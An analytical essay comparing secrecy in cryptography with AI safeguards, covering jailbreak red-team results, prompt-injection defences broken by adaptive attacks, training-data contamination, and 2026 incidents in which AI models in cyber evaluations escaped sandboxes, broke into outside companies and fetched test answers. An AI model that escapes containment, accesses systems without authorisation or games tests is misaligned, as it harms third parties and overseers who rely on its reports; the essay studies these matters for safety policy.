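According to the most popular account, the NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves in 1997 by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgot the wording. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) gives one version of this account and adds that it could not calm suspicions after the NSA and NIST had ruined their reputations. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda and others offered the bounty to whoever found the phrase.

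Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that an internal Claude model had solved the problem in under half an hour in October 2026. The NSA had generated the seeds with drand48, an ordinary random-number routine, started from the computer's clock, and not from a phrase. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed this with his own program. For P-256, the most important of the curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the NSA's program reached the published seed on its 1,842nd attempt.

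This leaves very little room for cheating. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 usable curves, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. In 2017 Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange described a way to plant a weak curve, but it needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many.

For reasons still unexplained, perhaps a bug, the program seems to have skipped about half of the seeds it should have accepted. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this. Someone with a billion options to try could also find a fairly common weakness. But other mathematicians have studied these curves for more than 25 years, and the more common a weakness is, the more likely they are to come across it.

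Most specialists had always trusted the curves. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, still considers the doubts reasonable, because the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography, though nobody has measured by how much. He now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's rival design. Engineers are preparing to replace both with quantum-resistant methods.

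The NSA could have prevented this in 2000 by publishing the program and the starting times, which would have revealed nothing useful to an enemy. Later it could not have done so, because the people involved misremembered what had happened. An agency that withholds its reasons needs to write them down, or it may later be unable to defend an honest decision.

### A classified AI benchmark

The NSA now has a similar role in AI, since Executive Order 14409 lets its director use classified tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Its position is in one respect stronger than it was in cryptography, because the 2026 order reverses the roles set by the 1987 Act, which gave NIST the responsibility and made the NSA its adviser.

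Defenders of a secret benchmark could persuasively argue that it poses no backdoor risk because it is a measurement that nobody has to install, though it still leaves room for other kinds of abuse. DES and Dual_EC_DRBG were dangerous because other people's messages depended on them. No customer's messages depend on test questions, so a trick hidden in the questions would not let the NSA read anyone's email. Defenders could add that the agency has an obvious interest in noticing when a model becomes good at hacking.

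The NSA could set the threshold low to see more models. Developers in the programme can give the government early access to covered models, and a model that is good at finding software flaws would be valuable to the NSA, which breaks into foreign computers. The programme is voluntary, which limits this temptation if companies really can refuse.

The agency could also keep the test results to itself. A model that attacks real software during an evaluation may find unknown flaws. The NSA's defensive staff would want to tell the software's maker, while its offensive staff might prefer to save the flaws for later use. If the results are classified, the maker may never learn that the agency had a choice about whether to disclose them.

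The NSA might also leave its best methods out of the tests, for the same reason that IBM's designers kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis. A model could then score below the threshold despite being able to carry out the attacks that the agency wanted to keep secret, and the developer would find the result reassuring.

Officials could also treat companies unequally by moving the threshold or choosing harder questions for a developer they disliked. The developer could neither check its score nor sue under the order.

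The reply about measurement weakens further if officials begin to recommend changes. Suppose they tell a developer that adding a particular safeguard will keep its model below the threshold, but do not say why. The developer would then install something whose reasoning is secret, much as Juniper did. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of these things with AI models, but outsiders would also see none if it had.

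Skipjack is a better guide than DES to how outsiders would detect such problems. Critics of DES could count the possible keys themselves, but in 1993 the public had to rely on five people with access to Skipjack's secret design. Reviewers of a classified benchmark would need more time than those five had. They would also need to examine the whole process, including who sets the threshold and what happens to the flaws that models find, because Clipper's flaws lay outside its cipher. And they should ask whether somebody could misuse the tests, which NIST neglected to ask in 2006, as well as whether anybody has.

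The curve seeds suggest a simple precaution. Before testing begins, the NSA could put its questions and threshold in a file, add random text so that nobody can guess the contents from the file's hash, and publish the hash. When the agency retired the questions and released the file, anyone could hash it and confirm that the agency had not changed the test for a particular company.

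## Whether AI safeguards behave like ciphers

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an organisation's messages stay protected even if the enemy learns the system's design, because they depend on a key that can be replaced. An AI company that wants to rely on the principle has to know what its key is, and it does when it protects model weights. The company encrypts the stored model and gives staff credentials. If a thief copies a password but has not yet reached the weights, the company cancels the password and issues another. An outsider who knows how the storage works still cannot decrypt the model. This is ordinary computer security, so the lessons of cryptography apply directly.

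Safeguards against misuse do a different job from ciphers. A developer wants huge numbers of strangers, including chemists and security engineers, to use its model, while refusing the few who are building weapons. The developer can't give a key only to the honest users, because it usually doesn't know who they are.

### The missing key

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such safeguard, a set of AI models that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful conversations. Engineers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and to block. It might allow questions about high-school chemistry and block questions about purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers of both kinds. The engineers add translated and disguised versions and train the classifiers on the collection. In use,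 one classifier screens each request and another scores the answer token by token. If a score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

None of these parts works like a cipher's key. Replacing a key with a new random one makes everything an attacker knew about the old key worthless. The company can easily change the threshold, which is a single number, but an attacker does not have to know it. If the classifier gives a disguised request the same score as a homework question, the request will get through at any threshold that allows homework questions. The company could also train a new classifier, but that takes time, and the new one would be trained on similar examples and might make similar mistakes.

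Cryptographers can't prove that a practical cipher is unbreakable, but they can count its keys and calculate how much work the best known attack would take. AI developers have no such figure for a classifier. They can only report how long people have tried to get past it and how often they succeeded. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

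### Two opposite conclusions

One conclusion is that developers should hide the details of their safeguards, because the safeguards have no key to hide instead. Sharma and colleagues left certain details out of their paper "to preserve system security". Their worry is reasonable, because an attacker who knew the examples used to train a classifier could look for attacks they didn't cover. With a copy of the classifier, the attacker could test thousands of attacks in private and send the company only the one that worked.

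The opposite conclusion is that developers should assume attackers already know the details or can manage without them. Anyone with an account can keep probing a public model. This weakens the NSA's best argument for classifying its ciphers, which was that an attacker usually has to learn how a cipher works before looking for a flaw. Someone looking for a jailbreak can skip that step, because they only need to find wording that works and may never learn why it does.

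The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a developer can test its safeguards against people who know everything about them and still keep the details secret, as the NSA does with its ciphers. Whether it should do so depends on how long secrecy would delay attackers and how many helpful reviewers it would exclude.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to argue that secrecy deters honest hackers more than malicious ones. In their model, hackers choose whether to look for flaws in an open system or a closed one, and the closed one costs more to examine. Honest hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell it and usually gain more. If a flaw is worth $30,000 to an honest researcher and $300,000 to a criminal, secrecy that adds $50,000 to the cost of finding it will deter only the researcher. Park and Park prove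 that when there are enough hackers, malicious ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

The proof assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems without effort, and it does not automatically hold if everyone has to make a small effort. It also covers only who finds a flaw first. The time it takes to find one matters a great deal for AI safeguards, because a developer that repairs one flaw may have many others. The model gives developers a reason to make testing easy for honest researchers, but it can't show how long hiding a particular classifier would delay an attack.

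### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

Machine-learning researchers adopted Kerckhoffs's assumption after years of broken defences. From about 2013 they studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a program misjudge them, such as a photograph changed slightly so that the program mislabels it. Researchers published defences, often at leading conferences, and others kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that some defences had only hidden the signal that standard attack programs follow. The weakness remained, and attacks designed for those defences succeeded. In 2019 Carlini and others advised researchers to test defences against adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change the attack to suit it.

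Researchers then forgot this lesson when they moved on to language models, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They were testing new defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences more seriously. Some of these were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page so that an AI model reading it acts against its user. The team used more than 500 people in an online contest, and programs that revised their attacks in response to the results.

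| Type of defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (3 defences) | Extra text tells the model what to trust or refuse | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | The model practises on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate classifier screens the text | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden checks (2) | The system uses information the attacker should not have | 76% to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

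Most of these defences were originally reported to let through almost no attacks. One had let through 2% of attacks on a standard test, but it let through 96% of the new ones.

The results show that the defences could fail, but not how long they would delay a typical criminal. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power. When they attacked the filters, they also gave the attack program each filter's confidence score, which a commercial service could withhold. They kept each defence's original tests, so the rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defences.

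### The same defence, known and hidden

Of the 12 defences, the hidden checks are the most like a cipher's key. One of them, Data Sentinel, has a model repeat a secret word while it reads a suspicious text. If the model fails to do so, Data Sentinel treats the text as having taken control of it. The owner can change the word as often as they like, but that would not have stopped Nasr and colleagues, because their attacks did not depend on learning it.

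The other, MELON, provides a rare direct comparison between attackers who know a defence and attackers who don't. It runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a hidden substitute, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. An attack program given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Given full access to the published paper and the code, it succeeded 95% of the time.

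Secrecy therefore helped somewhat here, raising the share of attacks that MELON stopped from 5% to 24%. But the attacking program still succeeded about three times out of four without information about the defence, as one would expect if attackers can look for a flaw without studying the design. The experiment covered one defence protecting one model. Nasr and colleagues also measured how often the attacks worked, not how much time secrecy added, so a company could not learn from the results whether obscurity would hold off an attacker for a month.

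### Anthropic's challenges

Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers. The attackers were mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject. The company worries more about such a technique than about a jailbreak that gets one answer, because making a chemical weapon takes many steps and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

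| System tested | Effort | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | $95,000 in total |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | Four passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 in total |
| Second generation, reported January 2026 | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak | Rewards of up to $35,000 |

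Sharma and colleagues described the prototype's general design to the people attacking it, who still found no universal jailbreak. This suggests that the classifiers didn't depend on keeping that design secret. However, the prototype had a large advantage because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to sell it.

One attack on the prototype seemed to have succeeded until the team traced the result to a programming error. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had signaled it to stop. The fault was in the surrounding software, as with Heartbleed, and nobody could have found it by reading a description of the classifiers.

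The public demonstration ran for five days before people began to pass all the questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the tests, points out that the conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

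The second generation looks stronger and is far more practical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious flaw, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions. An older design had 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would produce three or four in 198,000. If flaws turn up at random, a system no better than the old one would still show one or none about one time in nine. The improvement is likely, but the test was too short to be certain.

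A system may also be vulnerable even if no one breaks it in a paid contest. Participants in another contest found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version of the system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the contest found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These challenges measured the strength of the classifiers but not the value of keeping their design secret. To measure that value, Anthropic would have to give the design to one group of attackers, withhold it from another group of equal skill, and compare how long each took to break the classifiers.

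### Hiding that a safeguard exists

A developer can hide a safeguard's existence, design, or exact settings. Hiding its existence is attractive because an attacker who is refused knows to try again, while one who receives a plausible but useless answer may think the attack has worked.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the system silently give worse answers to users who asked for help training a frontier language model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes a backlash so intense that the company quickly agreed to send such requests openly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. One critic had called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned".

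The secrecy also confused honest testers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professionals could not readily tell whether they were measuring the new model or a lesser one under the same name. This safeguard was aimed at people training rival models, not people making weapons, so the episode doesn't show how well a concealed safeguard would work against criminals. It does show that a company may quickly have to disclose a safeguard that affects what paying customers receive.

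Background monitoring is easier to conceal because it doesn't change the answers a customer receives. Anthropic has said that it analyses patterns of misuse after the event, and it can say so without revealing which patterns it looks for, so the monitoring resembles Swire's hidden camera.

### Hiding how it is built

Anthropic publishes a good deal about the design of its safeguards. For Fable 5, it listed the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers should always block, such as writing ransomware, and those they should allow, such as debugging. It also blocks some requests that fall in between, which both attackers and defenders might make. The company also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. Honest users need some of this information to know what they can use the model for.

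The MELON experiment suggests that hiding a design makes attacks fail somewhat more often, but better engineering has clearly slowed attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the second of which took the institute's experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) puts the times at about 10 minutes for the first model and 7 hours for the second. He attributes such gains to investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models.

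Even so, the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Seven hours is a great improvement on ten minutes, but cryptographers would still reject a cipher that an expert could break in that time.

Davies also reports that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can examine it, alter it, remove any outside classifier and keep using the same copy after the developer has fixed a flaw. The figure combines all these advantages, not just the loss of secrecy, so it doesn't measure how much harm a developer would do by publishing the design of a safeguard that runs on its own servers.

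### Hiding the exact settings

The exact settings include the thresholds, the learned numbers inside a classifier and any private text that the system adds to a request. Cunningham and colleagues published the formula for combining two scores, which gives 55% of the weight to one and 45% to the other, but not the threshold for blocking an answer. Someone trying to copy the system could learn a great deal from their paper, but an attacker would still have to experiment to find out which requests the system blocks.

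Attackers can learn some of a system's settings by sending increasingly suspicious requests and noting where the refusals begin. This takes time and may draw attention, but nobody seems to have measured how much it delays them. The argument for withholding the settings is still strong, because few honest readers would need them. A researcher can judge whether a company blocks the right kinds of request without knowing whether its threshold is 0.58 or 0.62.

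A company can change settings quickly, as it can a key. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5 returned to the market. Anthropic made the change because the safeguard was stopping too many legitimate users, but it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Settings are a poor substitute for a key, however, because changing them involves a trade-off. A bank can replace one random key with another without inconveniencing its customers, but a developer that tightens a threshold refuses more honest people, and one that loosens it lets more dangerous requests through.

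### Rapid updates

Fast repair can partly make up for the missing key, and Fable 5 is a recent test of this. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past the model's filters in under 48 hours and obtained instructions for cyberattacks and chemical processes. The US government imposed its export controls the same day, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities.

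Anthropic judged that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor, because they did not unlock the core harmful behaviour its classifiers are meant to block. It found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced for Amazon.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, warn that developers who grade jailbreak reports themselves have an incentive to understate how severe the jailbreaks are. In this case, outsiders could at least weigh Anthropic's reasons, because the company named the models it compared.

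By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. The repair took at most two and a half weeks, during which the company withheld the model from all users. That is faster than replacing the ciphers in a radio network but slower than changing a key. A new key also shuts out everyone who held the old one, whereas the new classifier was aimed at one known technique.

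Fixing one jailbreak may leave others working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. They say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. An attacker who keeps a working jailbreak private can therefore go on using it until the company notices or someone else reports it.

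### Rate limits and account bans

Banks can use a weak secret safely because they limit guesses. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, but a thief who gets three tries before the machine keeps the card will probably fail. An AI developer could similarly limit how many suspicious requests each account may send.

The challenge to Anthropic's second-generation classifiers gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. Attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious flaw. If a company closed each account after 100 suspicious attempts, a search of that length would use up nearly 2,000 accounts. The true number could be much smaller, because a skilled attacker might need fewer attempts, make many that aroused no suspicion, or practise on another company's model.

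The comparison with a PIN also fails when it comes to reuse. A thief who guesses a PIN can empty only one account, and the customer can then change the PIN, but someone who finds a jailbreak can use it from any account and share it. Bans make it harder to find the first working attack, but do little to stop people from using one that the developer hasn't detected.

Anthropic said after its 2025 demonstration that it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the system, but it did not test how much this would help. The case for rate limits and bans therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how attackers work, without measurements of how long these measures delay them. Bans can also deter honest testers, since probing an AI model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. In Park and Park's model, honest testers are the people a developer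 most needs to attract.

None of these measures works once an attacker has the weights and can test attacks in private.

### Credentials for dangerous abilities

A developer can restore a real key by restricting who may use a dangerous ability. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. If one of them misuses its access or loses a password, Anthropic can cancel that organisation's credential without affecting the others.

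Limiting some abilities to vetted users makes part of the misuse problem resemble protecting model weights. The company can publish how it vets applicants and which abilities it restricts, while keeping the credentials secret. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk security work with Fable 5, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

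Credentials create problems that a classifier avoids. A small hospital's security engineer may need the same help as a large bank's but find it harder to get approval. A spy may pass the vetting, and a criminal may steal an approved user's account. The public model also still depends on its classifiers, because anyone refused access to Mythos 5 can try to jailbreak Fable 5.

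## Containment standards when the model can read them

Unlike a cipher, a frontier model can learn from a paper about its own containment. Developers train models on enormous quantities of text copied from the public web. Publishing a containment standard therefore informs human thieves and critics, and may also inform the model it is meant to contain. Kerckhoffs's enemy had to capture the plans, whereas a developer may accidentally include them in its own model's training data.

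A model with web access can also find published text during a task. A developer can remove a document from the training data, but the model may still open it online.

### Tests that end up in the training data

Arithmetic tests give some of the clearest measurements of leakage. For years developers compared their models on GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems of the same style and difficulty and tested models on both sets. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the public problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. The strongest models showed little or no drop, so leakage had inflated some scores without making the test worthless.

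A containment test is more fragile than an arithmetic test because it uses behaviour in a few invented situations to predict behaviour in many real ones. Examiners might give a model a task it cannot finish honestly and watch whether it tries to leave its sandbox, the sealed computing environment it works in. A model that has learned this scenario may stay inside during the test but still leave when a real task goes wrong in an unfamiliar way.

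In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained an older Claude model directly on cases like those in one of their behavioural tests. The model's score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits did not. Accidental exposure to a published scenario is a much weaker influence than deliberate training, but it could also lead examiners to think a model behaves better than it does.

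Published test material has reached later models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes an early version of the model that sometimes produced details from the fictional scenarios in one of the company's published safety experiments. For instance, it referred to Jones Foods, an invented poultry company, as though Jones Foods had really been involved in its training.

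### Descriptions that change behaviour

A model can also pick up habits from text that merely describes an AI system. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of Context*, trained language models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin replies in German, but the training included no examples of it doing so. When the researchers then asked questions in English and told the model only that it was Pangolin, models could reply in German, and larger models did better. This worked only if the training data repeated each description in many different wordings. News stories, blog posts and arguments about a containment standard would supply that repetition, while an obscure standard might have little effect on a model.

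Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect on a larger scale by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them. The models were small by 2026 standards, and answering questions about what an AI system should do is very different from controlling a computer for hours.

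The researcher Alex Turner coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that models behave badly partly because they have learned that AI systems behave badly. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about why AI companies leave some safety work unpublished, lists this kind of data contamination as one legitimate reason to withhold research. It adds that the risk may not outweigh the benefits of publishing.

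None of these experiments tested a containment standard. They support withholding test scenarios and give some reason for care with vivid accounts of AI systems misbehaving. They provide much less evidence about a list of required controls, which describes what engineers should build and gives a model no character to imitate.

### Limits that depend on ignorance

The usual reply, taken from Kerckhoffs, is that a limit is weak if it works only while the model does not know about it, because a capable model can discover it by experiment. RAND's cap on outgoing data does not depend on the model's ignorance.

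The incidents of summer 2026 support this reply. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. Secrecy did not keep the models in, even though nobody had published the flaw and neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew it existed.

Secrecy also excludes researchers who would look for such weaknesses. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, outsiders have to guess what the large companies are studying, so they may repeat finished work or neglect a problem because they assume a company is handling it. The essay cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Its other evidence comes mostly from conversations with current and former employees, who disagreed about how hard it was to publish. This evidence shows that companies withhold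 some safety research, but not how much publishing it would improve safety.

### Keeping documents out of the training data

Authors who want people to read a document but do not want models to learn it can add a canary string, a long random code included as a request to developers not to train on the document. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete whatever contains it.

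Canary strings work only if every developer properly filters out the documents that contain them. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carried a canary string, but parts of it got into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI found the mistake and left BIG-bench out of its published results, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Canary strings also fail when a newspaper article or forum post accurately summarises a marked test scenario without copying the string.

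Filtering training data by subject also catches unmarked copies. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not noticeably harm the models' unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models protected in other ways, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

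That last result limits what filtering can do for containment, since a model that can search the web can find a standard that its developer removed from its training data. Companies also want models to help their engineers find faults in sandboxes, and a model trained on nothing about containment would probably be worse at this. Filtering therefore suits a narrow set of documents, such as test scenarios and transcripts, better than a whole field.

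### Rules that a model should learn

If text about AI systems influences models, publishing good rules may improve their behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models misbehaved less after training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and is separate from the list of blocked content that guides Anthropic's classifiers. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. In one test, which used fictional ethical dilemmas, training a model to advise people facing their own dilemmas helped most, cutting misbehaviour to about zero.

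Anthropic ran these experiments itself and deliberately trained on documents it had chosen, so a standard that happens to be on the web would have a smaller effect. The result still reverses the simplest argument for secrecy, because a developer may want its model to know the containment rules thoroughly. OpenAI now plans to include more of this material early in training, covering the dangers of unauthorised access and of actions that harm third parties, and to filter out synthetic text that could reinforce bad behaviour.

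A model needs to know some containment rules before it can follow them. During the tests in which Claude models attacked real companies, the prompts falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems it could attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if an engineer makes a mistake with the network, whereas a false claim may lead the model to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

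Anthropic later tested how much such information mattered by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive and stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Since telling a model the rules is not always enough to stop it, developers still need technical barriers.

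### From Hugging Face to Google

Between July and September 2026, four leading developers acknowledged that their models had entered outside companies' computer systems during security tests.

| Developer | When it happened | Public disclosure | What led to the disclosure | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | 21 July | Internal alerts, which OpenAI matched to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced | The name of one affected service |
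| Anthropic | From January 2026 | 30 July; a further case on 9 September | A search of its records after OpenAI's disclosure | The organisations' names and most transcripts |
| Meta | Not stated | 5 August | A report in The Information | The company entered and what the model was trying to do |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September | A report in The Wall Street Journal | The whole episode, for about seven weeks after Google learned of it |

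The programmer Simon Willison traces the story back to an 11 May paper that introduced ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can turn software flaws into working attacks. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in while taking the ExploitGym test. They had inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions and had gone looking for them. Test answers usually leak by ending up in a model's training data, but here the models retrieved the answers themselves.

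Anthropic says OpenAI's announcement prompted its own search. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it examined 141,006 test runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access. The earliest of the six dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without a reason to look, Anthropic might have found these cases much later or not at all.

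All three incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular, a security company that several developers use. Anthropic told Irregular about them on 27 July. A spokesperson told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that Irregular then notified "relevant labs" before the end of the month. Meta and Google had also used Irregular, and both had cases with the same kind of cause, a test environment that should have been sealed but was connected to the internet.

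OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's search. It probably also contributed to the discoveries at Meta and Google, through Anthropic's warning to Irregular. But neither Meta nor Google is known to have searched its own records because of what OpenAI published, and Irregular was also running its own investigation.

Meta and Google said nothing in public until reporters had learned of the incidents. Gizmodo noted that Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after The Information had reported it. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. Google had concluded that its incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), but it did notify the companies whose systems Gemini had entered. Gemini guessed passwords until it got in in one case, and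 used credentials from a public repository in the other two. The model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

Other developers may have missed little technical information because of Google's silence. Irregular had already warned its customers privately and repaired the fault, and Anthropic had publicly described the same kind of failure. The public missed more, because for seven weeks outsiders could not know that a fourth developer had the problem. Developers and testing firms that didn't work with Irregular also depended on what others chose to publish.

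### What publication added

OpenAI's account was more useful to its rivals than a bare admission would have been, because Anthropic could use the details to build simulations of the incident. Anthropic then trained an experimental model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, and put it into the simulations. The model tried to break out and attack other systems. None of the production models Anthropic tested behaved as badly, which suggests that poorly built training tasks can contribute to such incidents. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details.

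OpenAI's later technical report identified another cause that any examiner can check for: tasks the models could not solve properly, which led them to look for another way. None of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on their improvised message board. Anthropic now asks its testers to confirm before each evaluation that the challenge can be solved.

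The same report shows how a warning can fail to spread within a company. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same activity, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI had not classified any of this, but the people who could have interpreted the signs had not seen them.

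Outside review improved Anthropic's account too. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluation group METR, the company found a set that its July search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. On 9 September it withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept stating that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had acted recklessly. The quick July report alerted other companies within days, but people who read only that version got an explanation that was too reassuring.

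Disclosure remained mostly voluntary. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. On 16 September, OpenAI announced six more cases of misbehaviour, the earliest from the previous October. It also set itself deadlines of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. Complex cases, including most that involve other companies, have no fixed deadline, so disclosing an incident like the one at Hugging Face could still take much longer.

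On 30 July, ARI (2026) and other groups sent President Trump a letter asking for clear rules requiring transparency about such incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress a week earlier, would not provide them. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill requires reports only for a short list of grave events, and only if they occur outside "structured testing", whereas all the break-ins described here occurred during tests.

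### Which containment material to publish

The principles of containment benefit from publication. Anthropic advises outside testers to seal the sandbox by default, check the seal before each evaluation, state what is out of bounds and monitor the run as it happens. Reading this advice does not give a model a way out, but it may lead a testing firm to close an open connection, and a customer can ask whether the firm has done so.

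Publishing required properties helps for the same reason. A standard can require that no single failure give a model access to the internet, and that engineers prove this by having a model try to escape under close supervision. It can do so without publishing the network diagram. For example, OpenAI has announced that it is adding decoys to its research systems, but has not revealed where they are.

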